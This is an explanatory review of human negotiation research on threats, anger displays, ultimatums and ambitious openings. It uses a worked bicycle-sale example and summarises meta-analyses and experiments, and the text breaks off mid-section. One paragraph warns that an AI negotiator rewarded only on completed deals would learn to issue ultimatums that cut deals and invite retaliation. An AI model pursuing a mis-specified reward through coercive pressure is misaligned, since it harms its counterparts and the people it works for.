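# When threats and hardball tactics pay: the evidence from human negotiation research

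## What counts as a threat or hardball tactic, and what counts as paying

Hardball tactics are ways of applying pressure to get a better deal in a negotiation, such as threatening the other side, showing anger, declaring an offer final, or opening with an extreme demand and hardly moving from it. Economists were working out the logic of threats in the 1950s, and psychologists have since run many experiments on how people respond to them. Pressure often wins a better price from the people who go on to agree. Whether it pays is harder to say, because some people walk away, some sign and then retaliate, and some never deal with the same person again.

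### One sale and its vocabulary

A woman is selling a used bicycle. A shop will give her $400 for it, and a potential buyer could get an equally good one elsewhere for $500. The shop's $400 is her *alternative*, what she gets if they make no deal. It sets her *reservation value*, the worst deal she would still prefer to no deal, which is just over $400 if she cares only about money. The buyer's reservation value is just under $500. The prices in between form the *bargaining zone*, the range of deals that both prefer to no deal.

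An *impasse* is a negotiation that ends without a deal. Here it would waste $100 that the two could have split. But an impasse is not always a mistake. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) point out in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* that when the two sides' limits do not overlap, both should prefer to part without a deal. If the shop had offered $520, the woman would do better to send the man away.

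Haggling over the price alone is *distributive* negotiation, because every extra dollar she gets comes from him. If they also had to settle the collection date and whether the lights were included, and he cared about the lights far more than she did, they could trade across the issues and both come out ahead. A negotiation that allows such trades is *integrative*.

If they agree on $450, her *agreement value*, what she gains from the deal, is the $50 above the shop's offer. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) notes that this measure exists only when the parties reach a deal, and that many researchers have dropped impasses from their analyses. The paper also tracks *subjective value*, which is how a negotiator feels afterwards about the outcome, the process, the relationship and themselves. A man who has paid $490 and feels cheated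 has low subjective value, and he may complain to her later.

### Telling the tactics apart

A *threat* is a statement that one will harm the other side unless it complies. The man makes a threat if he says he will post a damning review of the seller unless she takes $410. If she believes him and expects the review to do $30 of damage, refusing him leaves her with $370 instead of $400, which lowers the minimum price she would accept.

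An *ultimatum* is a final offer that the other side must accept or refuse without further bargaining. A seller who says "$460, take it or leave it" threatens no punishment beyond the lost sale. Schelling (1980), the economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* shaped most later thinking about threats, treats a binding final offer as a way to turn open-ended haggling into a game of two moves, in which the seller makes an offer and the buyer accepts or refuses it.

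Schelling also separates threats from *warnings*, and he uses "threat" more narrowly than most people do. In his sense, a threat is a declaration that you will do something you would plainly prefer not to do if the moment came. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, because you would have every reason to do it, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. In the garage, the seller's "I'd sooner sell it to the shop" is a warning if the man has offered $390. If he has offered $430, it is a threat, because selling to the shop would leave her $30 worse off. He doesn't know her reservation value, so the two sound the same to him.

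The distinction is even harder to apply in experiments. In *Hot or cold* (Sinaceur, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2011), participants received threatening or angry messages from a simulated counterpart, which has no interests and so nothing it would prefer not to do. Such an experiment can show whether people believe the messages and yield to them. Only the broad definition of a threat is therefore usable for interpreting the data.

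An *anger display* is a show of anger at the other side's offer or conduct, whether or not the person feels it. Sinaceur and colleagues argue that anger carries an implied threat, but a seller who writes that an offer makes her furious names no consequence, so the buyer has to guess at one. Jang and Bottom, in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, study feigned anger and distinguish it from the anger of someone who feels wronged. The two may well have different effects, and a scripted angry message always expresses feigned anger.

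A *hardline strategy* means opening with a high demand and conceding little and slowly throughout the negotiation. In-Mind's *The price is right* describes its opposite, a *softline strategy*, as a moderate opening followed by more and larger concessions, especially at the beginning. A hardline seller asks $495 and comes down five dollars at a time, while a softline seller asks $465 and drops to $450 at the first request. A hardliner need not raise her voice or threaten anybody. But according to the textbook portrait in O'Reilly's *Tough versus Soft Negotiators*, she will often reject offers inside the bargaining zone, and so lose workable sales. Mertes and colleagues use "hardline bargaining" more broadly, for a family of tactics that includes threats and deception, so studies of hardline bargaining may cover different behavior.

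Threats also differ in what they demand. If the man threatened to withdraw his offer should she show the bicycle to anyone else tonight, he would be trying to *deter* her from doing something. If he threatened to post the review unless she came down to $410, he would be trying to *compel* her to act. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book on military strategy, Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for threats that demand action and argued that they are harder to make convincing. His example is a pair of cars. If I park across your path, I need do nothing more, and you decide whether we collide. If you threaten to ram me unless I move, that decision is still yours, and I will doubt you until you are going too fast to stop. Often the only way to commit to a punishment is to start it and keep it up until the other side gives in, as in a strike, so the threatener has to be able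 to bear it for that long. Most threats in a price negotiation compel, since they demand a concession that the other side has not yet made.

### Why anyone believes a threat

Suppose a buyer and seller each know the other's limit. Whatever price either insists on, the other knows they would retreat from it rather than lose the sale. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that this knowledge doesn't settle the price. Bargaining ends when one side concedes because it thinks the other will not. A side therefore gains an advantage if it can make its own retreat impossible or ruinous and let the other side see this.

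Schelling gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would really refuse to pay it. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Real commitments are looser, as when union officials who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 persuade their members that management can easily afford $2. The officials would then risk their positions by accepting less, and management can see that.

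Threats pose the harder problem because carrying one out can hurt the threatener too. A union that calls a costly strike over a few cents hurts itself as well as the firm, and once the firm has refused, the strike can no longer serve the threat's purpose. Schelling writes that the threatener has no incentive to carry out such an act, either before the event or after it. He does have an incentive to bind himself in advance, because the threat wins the concession, and if it succeeds he never has to act. The more certain he is to follow through, the less likely he is to need to. He can stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver can, since it has a reputation to keep up for later accidents. Any visible loophole weakens the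 threat, because the other side will expect the threatener to use it.

The same device produces stalemates. Two people bargaining by letter may each sign a binding final offer before the other's arrives, and then neither can move. A negotiator may also commit to a figure that the other side truly cannot accept. After a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment, but they disagree about how, because the outcome depends on the way they undo it.

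Schelling's argument is logical reasoning supported by anecdotes, and the anecdotes have critics. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that his microeconomic outlook led him to misrepresent the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam. Schelling himself considered it mainly an empirical question who can commit, how, and with what assurance that the other side will notice. In the house example, he says the buyer's bet wins unless the seller is enraged and withholds the house out of spite, so how well the tactic works on real people depends partly on how many sellers would do that.

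### The payoff test

A tactic pays when the negotiator ends up better off, on average, than she would have without it. For a single encounter the condition is

p(T) × v(T) − c > p(0) × v(0)

where p is the chance of a deal, v is the gain over having no deal, and c is the expected cost of carrying out the threat. T marks the negotiation with the tactic and 0 the same negotiation without it. An impasse counts as zero, since she still has the shop.

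In an invented example, the seller has many bicycles to sell and closes 90% of her negotiations at $450 when she bargains in the ordinary way. She gains $50 on each sale, or 0.9 × 50 = $45 per negotiation on average. If she gives an ultimatum, the buyers who accept pay $458, and she gains $58. The ultimatum matches that $45 average when p(T) × 58 = 45, so at least 77.6% of her negotiations must still end in a deal. She can lose about 12 of the 90 deals she used to make in every hundred negotiations, or roughly one in seven, before the ultimatum earns her less than ordinary bargaining.

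Whether the ultimatum pays depends heavily on her alternative. If the shop offers $440 instead of $400, the same two prices gain her $10 and $18, and the ultimatum pays as long as more than about 56% of her negotiations end in a deal. She can risk more failed sales because she loses less on each one.

Carrying out an ultimatum costs the seller nothing beyond the lost sale, so c is zero. If she instead threatens to punish buyers who refuse, and punishes each one at a cost of $20, then c is (1 − p(T)) × 20 and the break-even chance of a deal rises from 77.6% to 83.3%. She could save the $20 by backing down, but people notice. *Threats in Negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, recounts how Donald Trump threatened in March 2019 to close the Mexican border and backed down a week later. It warns that nobody heeds threats from a person who routinely retreats.

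If the parties will meet again, or other people will hear how the seller behaves, she also has to subtract the expected later losses. If 85% of negotiations still end in a deal after the $20 threat, she averages 0.85 × 58 − 3 = $46.30, which is $1.30 more than ordinary bargaining. But a contented buyer might have sent a friend to her for another bicycle, a sale worth $45. If the threat lowers the chance of that sale by three percentage points, her expected loss is $1.35, and ordinary bargaining would have been slightly better.

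This arithmetic matters for an AI negotiator rewarded for its payoffs, because training pushes the system towards whatever the reward counts. If developers average the gain over completed deals only, ultimatums score higher ($58 against $50), and they will get an agent that issues them even where they cut the share of deals to 70% and the average over all negotiations from $45 to $40.60. If developers score an impasse as zero but stop counting at the moment of agreement, the reward will still leave out retaliation and lost business.

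### Where the numbers come from

Published studies seldom report results in dollars. Psychologists often use *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups), with a small downward correction because small samples exaggerate the ratio. With 20 people in each group, the correction is about 2%. If bicycle prices in an experiment had a standard deviation of $16, a rise from $450 to $458 would be a g of about 0.5. If the standard deviation were $4, the same g would mean a rise of about $2. The payoff test therefore requires the standard deviation as well as g, to convert the effect into dollars.

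In a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies, Petrowsky and colleagues found that negotiators who opened with an ambitious offer got more valuable agreements for themselves than those who opened moderately (g = 1.14). If scores follow a bell curve, the average ambitious opener did better than about 87% of the moderate ones. This is a very large effect, but it averages over quite different settings, and they estimate that the middle 80% of true effects run from −0.12 to 2.40, or from roughly none to extremely large. The average also covers only negotiations that ended in a deal, so it helps estimate v(T) but not p(T). They calculate a separate g for impasses, but converting it into a change in the chance of a deal requires knowing how often deals fail without the tactic.

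Much of the experimental evidence on pressure comes from *scripted counterparts*, programs or actors whose offers and messages the experimenter fixes in advance. Jang and Bottom reported that 85% of the 142 studies Adam and Brett had gathered for a 2015 review of anger in negotiation used human or computer stand-ins. Every participant faces the same offers in the same order and only the message differs, so a difference in concessions must come from the message. But a program loses nothing by sending threats and does not get angry in return, so a quarrel cannot build up the way it does between two people. Only 6% of the reviewed studies tied payoffs directly to the bargaining outcome, and giving way to an unpleasant stranger is easy when you lose almost nothing by it. Only 20% included any interaction after the bargaining, so most could not measure later losses.

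*Live pairs*, in which both negotiators are participants, let researchers study the sender as well as the receiver. In one of their own studies, Jang and Bottom paired buyers and sellers of software and paid them in cash according to the result. Some buyers could earn up to $2.50 more by convincing the seller that they were angry. After a deal, the seller chose in private how much costly effort to put into the project, so a resentful seller could retaliate and the researchers could observe it. But the researchers did not control the tactic itself. Of 37 buyers with a cash incentive to show anger, 11 earned none of the bonus. A weak result from live pairs can therefore mean that the tactic fails, or that many people are bad at using it.

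*Field records* come from real negotiations and include sale prices, strike logs and the files of mediated disputes. The stakes are real, and the consequences can last for years after the deal. Field records also give a better idea of how often talks collapse. Mertes and colleagues observe that impasse rates in experiments are typically lower than one would expect in the field, partly because experimenters penalise an impasse or hint that participants ought to agree. But nobody assigned the tactics in field records at random. A seller with a good offer from another buyer can risk an ultimatum, and she would probably have got a good price without one. Threats that work are also hard to find in the files, because when a firm gives in to avoid a strike, there is no strike to log. A researcher who studies only the threats that people carried out is therefore studying the ones that failed.

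## Estimating the gain from high demands and slow concessions

Since the 1960s, experimenters have measured what negotiators earn by opening high and conceding slowly. Two large meta-analyses pool their results, one for hardline strategies as a whole and one for opening offers.

### Two theories of toughness

In *Bargaining and Group Decision Making* (1960), Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker studied pairs of people who bargained as the only buyer and the only seller of a good. They explained the results by each bargainer's *level of aspiration*, the outcome he is aiming for. A buyer who gets a large concession early thinks he can get more and raises his target, but he lowers it if he gets nothing for a long time. On this theory, a generous seller encourages the buyer to hold out, so she should open high and concede little.

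Charles Osgood, a psychologist writing about the arms race, gave the opposite advice in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). His strategy, *graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, was for one side to make a small concession without being asked, invite the other to match it, and then keep matching the other side's responses. On this view, toughness provokes toughness and is most dangerous when a breakdown would badly hurt both sides.

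The early experiments gave some support to each. Petrowsky and colleagues recalculated many of them in a common unit (g). Chertkoff and Conley (1967) compared openings of $2,500 and $2,000 among 240 people, and the higher one led to a better final price for the side that made it (g = 0.92). Liebert and colleagues (1968) got almost the same figure, 0.89, from 40 people. Yukl (1974) varied the opponent's opening and its later concessions separately. An opening of $2,800 instead of $2,300 improved the opponent's final price by g = 2.20 if small concessions followed, and by 2.69 if large ones did. Each comparison involved only 20 people, so the gap between the two figures means little, but the high opening evidently worked even when large concessions followed.

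Mertes and colleagues describe three other experiments that looked at whether people reached a deal at all. Participants exchanged only numbers with what they thought was a person in another room or at the other end of a chat program. Hamner (1974) found more impasses when the counterpart matched only part of each concession, and Esser and Komorita (1975) found more when it delayed its concessions. Maxwell and colleagues (2003) found no reliable difference. With 16 to 24 people in each condition, any of the three could have missed a real effect or found a spurious one.

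Suppose the bicycle seller opens at $495 and the buyer at $405. If she matches his concessions dollar for dollar, they meet at $450. If she returns only a quarter of each concession, he comes up $72 while she comes down $18, and they meet at $477. He would still pay $23 less than elsewhere, so a buyer who cared only about money would keep bargaining until they agreed. She would then gain $77 over the shop's offer instead of $50. Hamner's result suggests that some buyers leave before reaching a deal.

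Later work supports one half of the aspiration theory, that negotiators with harder goals do better for themselves. Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner (2020), in *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations*, pooled experiments and found this effect whether or not the two sides could trade across issues. The specificity of the goal made no difference. So a seller who lowered the buyer's goal should expect to gain, though this evidence doesn't establish that toughness lowers it.

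### Hardline against softline

*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled 34 studies of distributive negotiation, with 135 effect sizes for economic outcomes and 30 for socioemotional ones, such as satisfaction and feelings about the other side. More than 7,000 people took part in the experiments, according to *Negotiation strategies*, a Leuphana University press text. On average, hardline negotiators earned more money. Softline negotiation led to better socioemotional outcomes, though this finding is based on much less data.

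Hardliners did best when the two sides could see each other, when the opponent was a man, when the instructions told negotiators to maximise their own outcome, and when negotiators knew the bargaining zone. Hüffmeier suggests in *Negotiation strategies* that dominance is easier to signal in person than by telephone or over the internet. If he is right, a negotiator who works entirely in text should expect less from a hard line than the average gain.

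Knowing the bargaining zone makes it safer to hold firm. If a buyer can get the same bicycle elsewhere for $500, a seller who knows this can ask $495 and refuse to move, but one who wrongly guesses that the buyer would pay $540 may hold firm at $520 and lose the sale. Many experimenters tell participants the limits, which sellers outside the laboratory can seldom find out, so their studies make hardline bargaining look safer than it is.

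The finding on gender is harder to interpret. According to the press text, a soft approach may work better with women because they are on average less concerned than men with demonstrating power and more willing to compromise. This is the researchers' own explanation, and the meta-analysis shows only that outcomes differed between studies. The same caution applies to all four conditions, because the studies were not randomly assigned to have visual contact or male opponents and may differ in other ways too.

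Softline negotiators earned the most when they accurately reciprocated the other side's concessions. In the bicycle sale, the seller would come down $10 when the buyer came up $10, and hold the price when the buyer didn't move. This fits Osgood's advice, but it also avoids the mistake that the aspiration theory warns about, because a buyer who gets a concession only by making one has no reason to think that waiting will get him more.

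Osgood's theory also implies that softliners should do better than hardliners when an impasse is likely and costly. Hüffmeier and colleagues expected this but did not find it. One possible reason is that a costly impasse also frightens the other side, who then concedes sooner. Another is that laboratory talks break down less often than real ones, so the hardliners in these studies may seldom have reached the impasses that were expected to hurt their results. If so, the result would be a poor guide for negotiators whose counterparts do walk away.

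### The effect of an ambitious opening

Petrowsky and colleagues examined only the opening, not slow concessions, using 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They estimated the gain in agreement value at g = 1.14, as given earlier. Ambitious openings also led to fewer deals (g = −0.42) and lower subjective value for recipients (g = −0.40). These drawbacks are smaller than the gain in standard deviations, but more consistent in direction. The middle 80% of true effects lies entirely below zero for both deals (−0.83 to −0.01) and subjective value (−0.64 to −0.17), while the range for the gain includes zero.

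The size of the opening offer seems to matter more than who makes the first one. Negotiators who moved first did somewhat better than those who moved second (g = 0.42), but estimates corrected for publication bias ranged from −0.13 to 0.32. When negotiators chose their own openings, higher openings correlated with better deals for the side that made them (r = 0.62). This correlation is weaker evidence of cause, because a seller with a good offer from someone else may both open higher and hold out for more.

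Studies also differ in how high an "ambitious" opening is. Petrowsky and colleagues calculate that each 1% difference between the high and low openings adds about 0.045 to g, so opening at $1,100 instead of $1,000 should produce an effect of about 0.45. In the bicycle example, an opening of $495 is 6.5% above one of $465, so the expected g is about 0.29. If prices have a standard deviation of $16, as assumed earlier, the seller gains less than $5 from the higher opening.

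They then ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 2,121 Americans, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. In the first, 1,052 people played a buyer who could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant. A scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Participants estimated how likely the talks were to fail, rated the relationship, and then made a counteroffer. The seller turned down anything below the opening price and asked for more until the buyer met that price or had made four counteroffers.

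Each $5 million increase in the seller's opening price raised the buyer's final counteroffer by about half a standard deviation. It also lowered the buyer's estimate of the chance of a deal by 0.40 standard deviations and subjective value by 0.43. But the scripted seller never conceded, and three of the four openings were above the buyer's limit, so a buyer who followed the instructions could not reach a deal in those conditions. The experiment therefore shows how far people will move towards a seller who makes no concessions, but not what price the two would have agreed on. The main measure of impasse is the participant's forecast before bargaining, although Petrowsky and colleagues report the same pattern in actual failures to reach a deal.

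#### Anger and power

After the bargaining, participants answered questions about possible reasons for their behavior, including how angry the opening had made them and how powerful the seller seemed. For the plant, Petrowsky and colleagues compared how well five of these reasons explained the expected chance of a deal. Anger accounted for 42% of the variation that the five together explained, and for about 40% in the same analysis of subjective value. When they compared seven reasons for the final counteroffer, anger accounted for only 2% of the explained variation, while how powerful the seller seemed accounted for 44%, the largest share.

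If these figures are right, concessions and breakdowns come from different reactions. Buyers conceded more to a seller who seemed powerful, and expected the talks to fail when the price had made them angry. A seller who could seem powerful without giving offence might therefore keep much of the gain with less risk of breakdown. But participants answered the questions about their reactions after making their offers and forecasts, so someone who had already decided that the talks were hopeless may have reported more anger as a result. Petrowsky and colleagues chose that order to avoid influencing the offers and forecasts, and acknowledge that it cannot show whether these or the reactions came first.

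*Anchoring*, the tendency of a number that people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it, is the usual explanation for the power of a high opening. In the experiments, buyers who faced higher prices did offer more money. Surprisingly, in answer to the same questions, they said they had thought less about the advantages of what was on sale. This counts against one account of anchoring, in which a high price draws the buyer's attention to those advantages.

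#### Several issues at once

In the second experiment, 1,069 people negotiated to buy a café, with several issues they could trade off against each other. Each step up in the seller's opening raised the final counteroffer by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 for the plant, a statistically reliable difference. The harm to the expected likelihood of a deal shrank only from 0.40 to 0.34, and the harm to subjective value from 0.43 to 0.39. Both of these reductions could be due to chance.

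In the meta-analysis, effects were also smaller when there were more issues, averaging 1.17 across all the measures of agreement value in single-issue negotiations and 0.71 in those with three or more. When there are several issues, the recipient can answer a high price by asking for something else. An opening offer on several issues can also give information away. If the bicycle seller's first message proposes collection on Saturday, which also suits the buyer, the buyer can pretend that Saturday is inconvenient and ask for $10 off.

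The evidence on complex negotiations is thin, however. Only three of the 38 studies that compared ambitious with moderate openings allowed trades or included issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. All 13 effects on impasses come from single-issue haggling. Apart from the café experiment, the pool has no evidence on whether ambitious openings prevent more or fewer deals when there are more issues to negotiate.

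### How far the estimate can be trusted

#### Publication bias

The estimate of 1.14 is probably too high. Researchers are more likely to submit statistically significant results, and journals are more likely to publish them, so published studies tend to overstate effects. Petrowsky and colleagues checked each of their estimates for this bias with seven methods. For ambitious openings, four found signs of it and three did not. The two methods they single out as suited to such varied studies also disagreed. One found more significant results than there should have been, and the other, which models how studies are selected for publication, found no bias.

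Two of the methods gave a corrected estimate. RoBMA averages over 36 statistical models that make different assumptions about the true effect and about selection. It gave a g of 0.56, with an interval from −0.02 to 1.19, which just includes zero. PET-PEESE uses the tendency of small, imprecise studies to report larger effects to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave 0.32, which differs reliably from zero, but the method can be inaccurate when studies vary as much as these do. Petrowsky and colleagues conclude that the effect is real and at least small to moderate, and their own preregistered experiments support their conclusion about its direction.

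The result of the payoff test depends heavily on the choice of figure. The table shows the result for each one in the invented bicycle sale, with the same $16 standard deviation and a seller who normally closes 90% of her negotiations at $450.

| Effect of the ambitious opening (g) | Rise in price | Share of negotiations that must still end in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14, uncorrected | $18 | 66% |
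| 0.56, RoBMA | $9 | 76% |
| 0.32, PET-PEESE | $5 | 82% |

She could lose 24 sales in every hundred negotiations and still break even if the uncorrected figure is right, but only eight if the lowest figure is right.

Correcting for bias hardly changed the estimates of the damage. None of the seven methods found bias in the effects on impasses. Only one found it in the effects on subjective value, and its correction moved the estimate only from −0.40 to −0.34. The finding for impasses is weak evidence, however, because 13 effects from seven studies give these methods little data for detecting bias.

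The −0.42 may understate the harm. Five of the 13 effects come from Yan and Pena-Marin (2017), who compared openings that were close together, in three cases less than 0.3% apart, such as $325,499 and $324,599. The higher of those two prices is not an ambitious opening, and all five effects are close to zero. The other eight have a simple average of about −0.60.

#### Counteroffers and missing deals

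Much of the evidence for the gain comes from counteroffers rather than completed sales. When a study stopped at the recipient's counteroffer, Petrowsky and colleagues counted that as the agreement value. Of the 187 effects behind the 1.14, 102 come from two sets of studies, by Leib and colleagues and by Maaravi and Segal, in which people read a scenario and named a counteroffer. The statistical weighting keeps those studies from dominating the average, and counteroffers and final agreements gave similar results across the whole pool. Still, people responding to a scenario can be more generous than buyers spending their own money.

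Averaging only completed sales can show a gain from high demands when there was none. Suppose half of the bicycle seller's buyers would settle at $440 and half at $460, for an average of $450. If she opens so high that the first group leaves and the second still pays $460, her average sale price rises by $10, though no buyer pays more than before. Her average gain per negotiation, counting failed negotiations as zero, falls from $50 to $30.

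Leaving out failed talks may have inflated the apparent gain from a high opening in an experiment that Schweinsberg and colleagues ran in 2012, with openings of £280 and £140. Petrowsky and colleagues calculated that the higher opening improved the final agreement by a very large g of 5.38, based on 35 people. When they included the impasses, the sample rose to 69 people and the effect became −0.50. Few studies allow this comparison. Of the 374 effects in the pool, 320 concern agreement value and only 13 concern impasses, and a later meta-analysis cannot recover failed talks that a researcher dropped before publishing.

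#### One-off encounters

Of the 374 effects, 357 come from negotiations in which the two sides dealt with each other only once, and 366 come from written scenarios, laboratory sessions or classroom exercises. 77 of the 90 studies used Western samples. For 267 effects, how the other side felt afterwards had little economic importance, even within the scenario participants were given.

In such a study, a recipient who feels cheated can do little beyond giving a low rating on a questionnaire. He cannot place his next order elsewhere or do the agreed work badly. The average effect on subjective value suggests that many recipients would have had a motive to retaliate. The 1.14 and its corrected versions therefore estimate what an ambitious opening earns up to the moment of agreement, from people who cannot retaliate later.

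## Estimating the gain from explicit threats

A buyer who faces a high opening price has to guess what will happen if he refuses it, unless the seller tells him by making a threat. In the best-known experiment on threats, players earned less when either side could punish the other. Later experimenters changed who could punish, how believable the threat was and what else the other side could do, and some got the opposite result.

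### The trucking game

The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published the experiment in 1960. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016) describes the set-up. Pairs of women imagined that they owned rival trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. Each started with $4 and earned 60 cents per delivery, minus one cent for every second the trip took. The quickest route for both companies ran along a one-lane road, and when the trucks met there, one had to back up. Each player could also take a long, winding road, but lost 10 cents on every trip that way.

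The obvious solution was to take turns. Suppose the main road takes 20 seconds and Bolt waits 20 seconds for Acme to pass. Acme earns 40 cents and Bolt 20, and they can swap places on the next trip. If both drive in and neither backs up for a minute, their trips take at least 80 seconds and each loses 20 cents or more.

Deutsch and Krauss then gave some players a gate that let them close the main road to the other truck and reopen it for their own. In some pairs only Acme had a gate, in some both players did, and in the rest neither did. Pairs without gates soon learned to share the road and on average made a profit. When only Acme had a gate, both women earned less than players in pairs without gates, although Acme lost less than Bolt. When both had gates, standoffs began at once and both players did worst of all. *The Face of Bargaining* reports the same order, with players having the most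 difficulty agreeing when both could threaten and maximising their payoffs only when neither could.

On these results, Acme would have earned more if neither player had a gate than by having the only one. When Acme had a gate, Bolt was better off without one of her own.

Closing a gate is not quite a threat, because it carries out the harm, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. *Social Psychological Threat Research* (Ramsey, 1974), a review written for the US Office of Naval Research, explains that Deutsch and Krauss defined a threat as communicating an intention to harm the other's interests. They assumed that people who had the means to threaten would use it, and that the other side would see hostility and then threaten back or refuse to yield. But they varied whether players had the means, so the game shows what can happen when bargainers are able to harm each other,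 rather than what happens when one person tells another what will follow a refusal.

### Gates as signals

Shomer, Davis and Kelley (1966) ran a version without the long road, so both players had to use the main road. According to Ramsey, pairs with two gates no longer necessarily did badly. Players treated the gates more as signals, and in the short run this could even increase cooperation. One possible reason the long road matters is that a player who has one can take it, losing 10 cents a trip, instead of giving way. Two players who must use the same road have to settle who goes first, and one can close a gate to signal "my turn".

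Players also improved with practice, whether or not they had gates. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes that many pairs learned to deal with the problem and improved their payoffs as the game went on.

When Deutsch and Krauss repeated the game with more opportunities for the players to communicate, the gates did as much damage as before. Krauss and Deutsch (1966) found that players reached better bargains if the experimenters had told them beforehand to propose fair terms, and that talk after a deadlock helped more than talk before one. So players can recover from a bad start, but by then they have already taken losses from the deadlock.

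Whether people think a threat is fair also affects how they respond to it. According to Ramsey, *Experimental studies of threats in interpersonal negotiations* (Kelley, 1965) emphasised the perceived legitimacy of a threat and the needs behind it. By 1973 Deutsch had come to a similar view, holding that the harmful effects were not inevitable and that people may accept a threat from someone with higher status or a greater need. In the early experiments, Acme had no better claim to the road than Bolt, so Bolt had good reason to see a closed gate as an unfair attempt to take it.

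### The power to punish

Harvey Hornstein (1965) tested whether larger possible punishments frighten people into agreement, using a bargaining game between players with equal or unequal power to hurt each other. According to Ramsey's summary, bargainers did better when the possible punishments were smaller, and when one player could threaten much more than the other. Peter Gumpert (1967) found that bargainers who could both threaten and punish were readier to make threats and more likely to be believed. But they also became more competitive and did worse in the bargaining, so being believed was evidently not enough to make their threats succeed.

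Horai and Tedeschi (1969) seem to have found the reverse. In their competitive two-person game, people complied more often when a threat was more credible and the punishment larger. But more compliance doesn't always mean more profit. Suppose a demand is worth $10 to the person who makes it, half of people agree to it without a threat, and refusal costs her nothing. She averages $5. If a threat raises agreement to 60%, but she spends $10 punishing each person who refuses, she averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = $2, which is $3 less even though more people agreed. The two sets of experiments may also differ because, on Ramsey's interpretation, only one side made threats in Horai and Tedeschi's game.

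The target's pride also makes threats riskier. Bert Brown (1968) found that people who had lost face in front of an audience that mattered to them were more likely to retaliate against a threat. A buyer who threatens the bicycle seller in front of her neighbours may therefore get a worse response than one who sends the same threat by text.

When people are free to choose whether to threaten, those with more power tend to threaten more. In Hornstein's game, players with far more resources than their opponents threatened more often, and threats declined as the players approached equality, even though equal players could still hurt each other badly. Smith and Leginski (1970) also found that people with more punitive power threatened more. Comparing people who threaten with people who don't therefore has the same problem as field records, because threateners often held the stronger position to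 begin with.

### Threats compared with anger

Scripted counterparts remove that problem, because the experimenter decides who receives a threat. Sinaceur and colleagues ran three such experiments over computers. In the first, angry messages won more concessions than neutral ones because participants read a threat into them. If anger works by implying a threat, an explicit threat should work at least as well.

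The second experiment, which Krakovsky (2012) describes in an article for Stanford's business school, tested this. Participants in separate rooms played the seller against a program with a fixed set of messages, believing that the buyer was another participant. Over six rounds of offers, some sellers read statements such as "I am very angry with your offer", and others read threats, including "Take it or leave it". When the messages came late, before rounds five and six, the angry buyer won slightly more than 14 of a possible 16 concessions and the threatening buyer about 15.5. Both won less when the messages came earlier, though threats still did better than anger. Neale and Sinaceur had already found that late threats work better than early ones, since people tend to dismiss an early threat as posturing.

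Sinaceur and colleagues attribute the gap to *poise*, meaning how confident a person seems and how much in control of their feelings and decisions. Participants saw more poise in the threatening buyer than in the angry one, and this difference statistically accounted for the extra concessions. Neale suggests that a calm threat is easier to believe because angry people say things they don't mean. In a follow-up, participants rated threatening negotiators as more likeable than angry ones, although they might well have liked a polite negotiator better than either.

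These results give only limited evidence of the gain from a threat. The difference of about 1.5 concessions is between two forms of pressure, so it does not measure the gain over an ordinary message. Sellers in both groups also came close to the maximum, which suggests that they conceded more readily than most people selling a real bicycle would. "Take it or leave it" is an ultimatum whose only penalty is the end of the talks, so the finding may not extend to threats of bad reviews or lawsuits.

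In the third experiment, threats still won more than anger even though the recipients had an attractive alternative to a deal. That is surprising, because a person who can do well elsewhere has little reason to fear that the buyer will leave. But the experiment again compared threats with anger, so a good alternative may have reduced what both tactics won.

Anger can still help a threat that people would otherwise doubt. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, participants played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The proposers saw a film clip of the other player's angry or neutral face, along with a written demand for either half of the money or 70% of it. The angry face increased their offers when the demand was for 70%, but made no difference when it was for half. People presumably already believe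 that someone will refuse less than half. Refusing 65% would mean giving up a lot of money, so that threat is harder to believe, and anger makes it more believable.

### Why someone would carry out a costly threat

Schelling's threatener had to bind himself in advance, because carrying out the threat would hurt him too. Economists Martin Dufwenberg, Flora Li and Alec Smith argue that anger can bind him instead, and they tested the idea on 294 participants in *Credible Threats* (2025). The paper is an unfinished draft that still contains working notes, so the details may change.

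In one game, the first player can share, which gives him $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If he grabs, the second player can accept, which gives him $17 and her $3, or punish him, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept the $3, so a first player who knew this would grab even if she had written "if you grab, I will punish" beforehand.

Now let the second player get angry. Dufwenberg and colleagues define her *frustration*, F, as the gap between the money she expected and the most she can still expect to get. Her satisfaction with an outcome is

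her own payoff − θ × F × his payoff

where θ measures how strongly frustration makes her want to hurt him. If she expected him to share, she expected $13. After a grab the best she can get is $3, so F is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, and punishing is worth zero. She punishes if θ is more than 3/170, or about 0.018. At that level each dollar he keeps bothers her as much as losing 18 cents of her own. But if she had expected the grab, F would be zero and she would take the $3.

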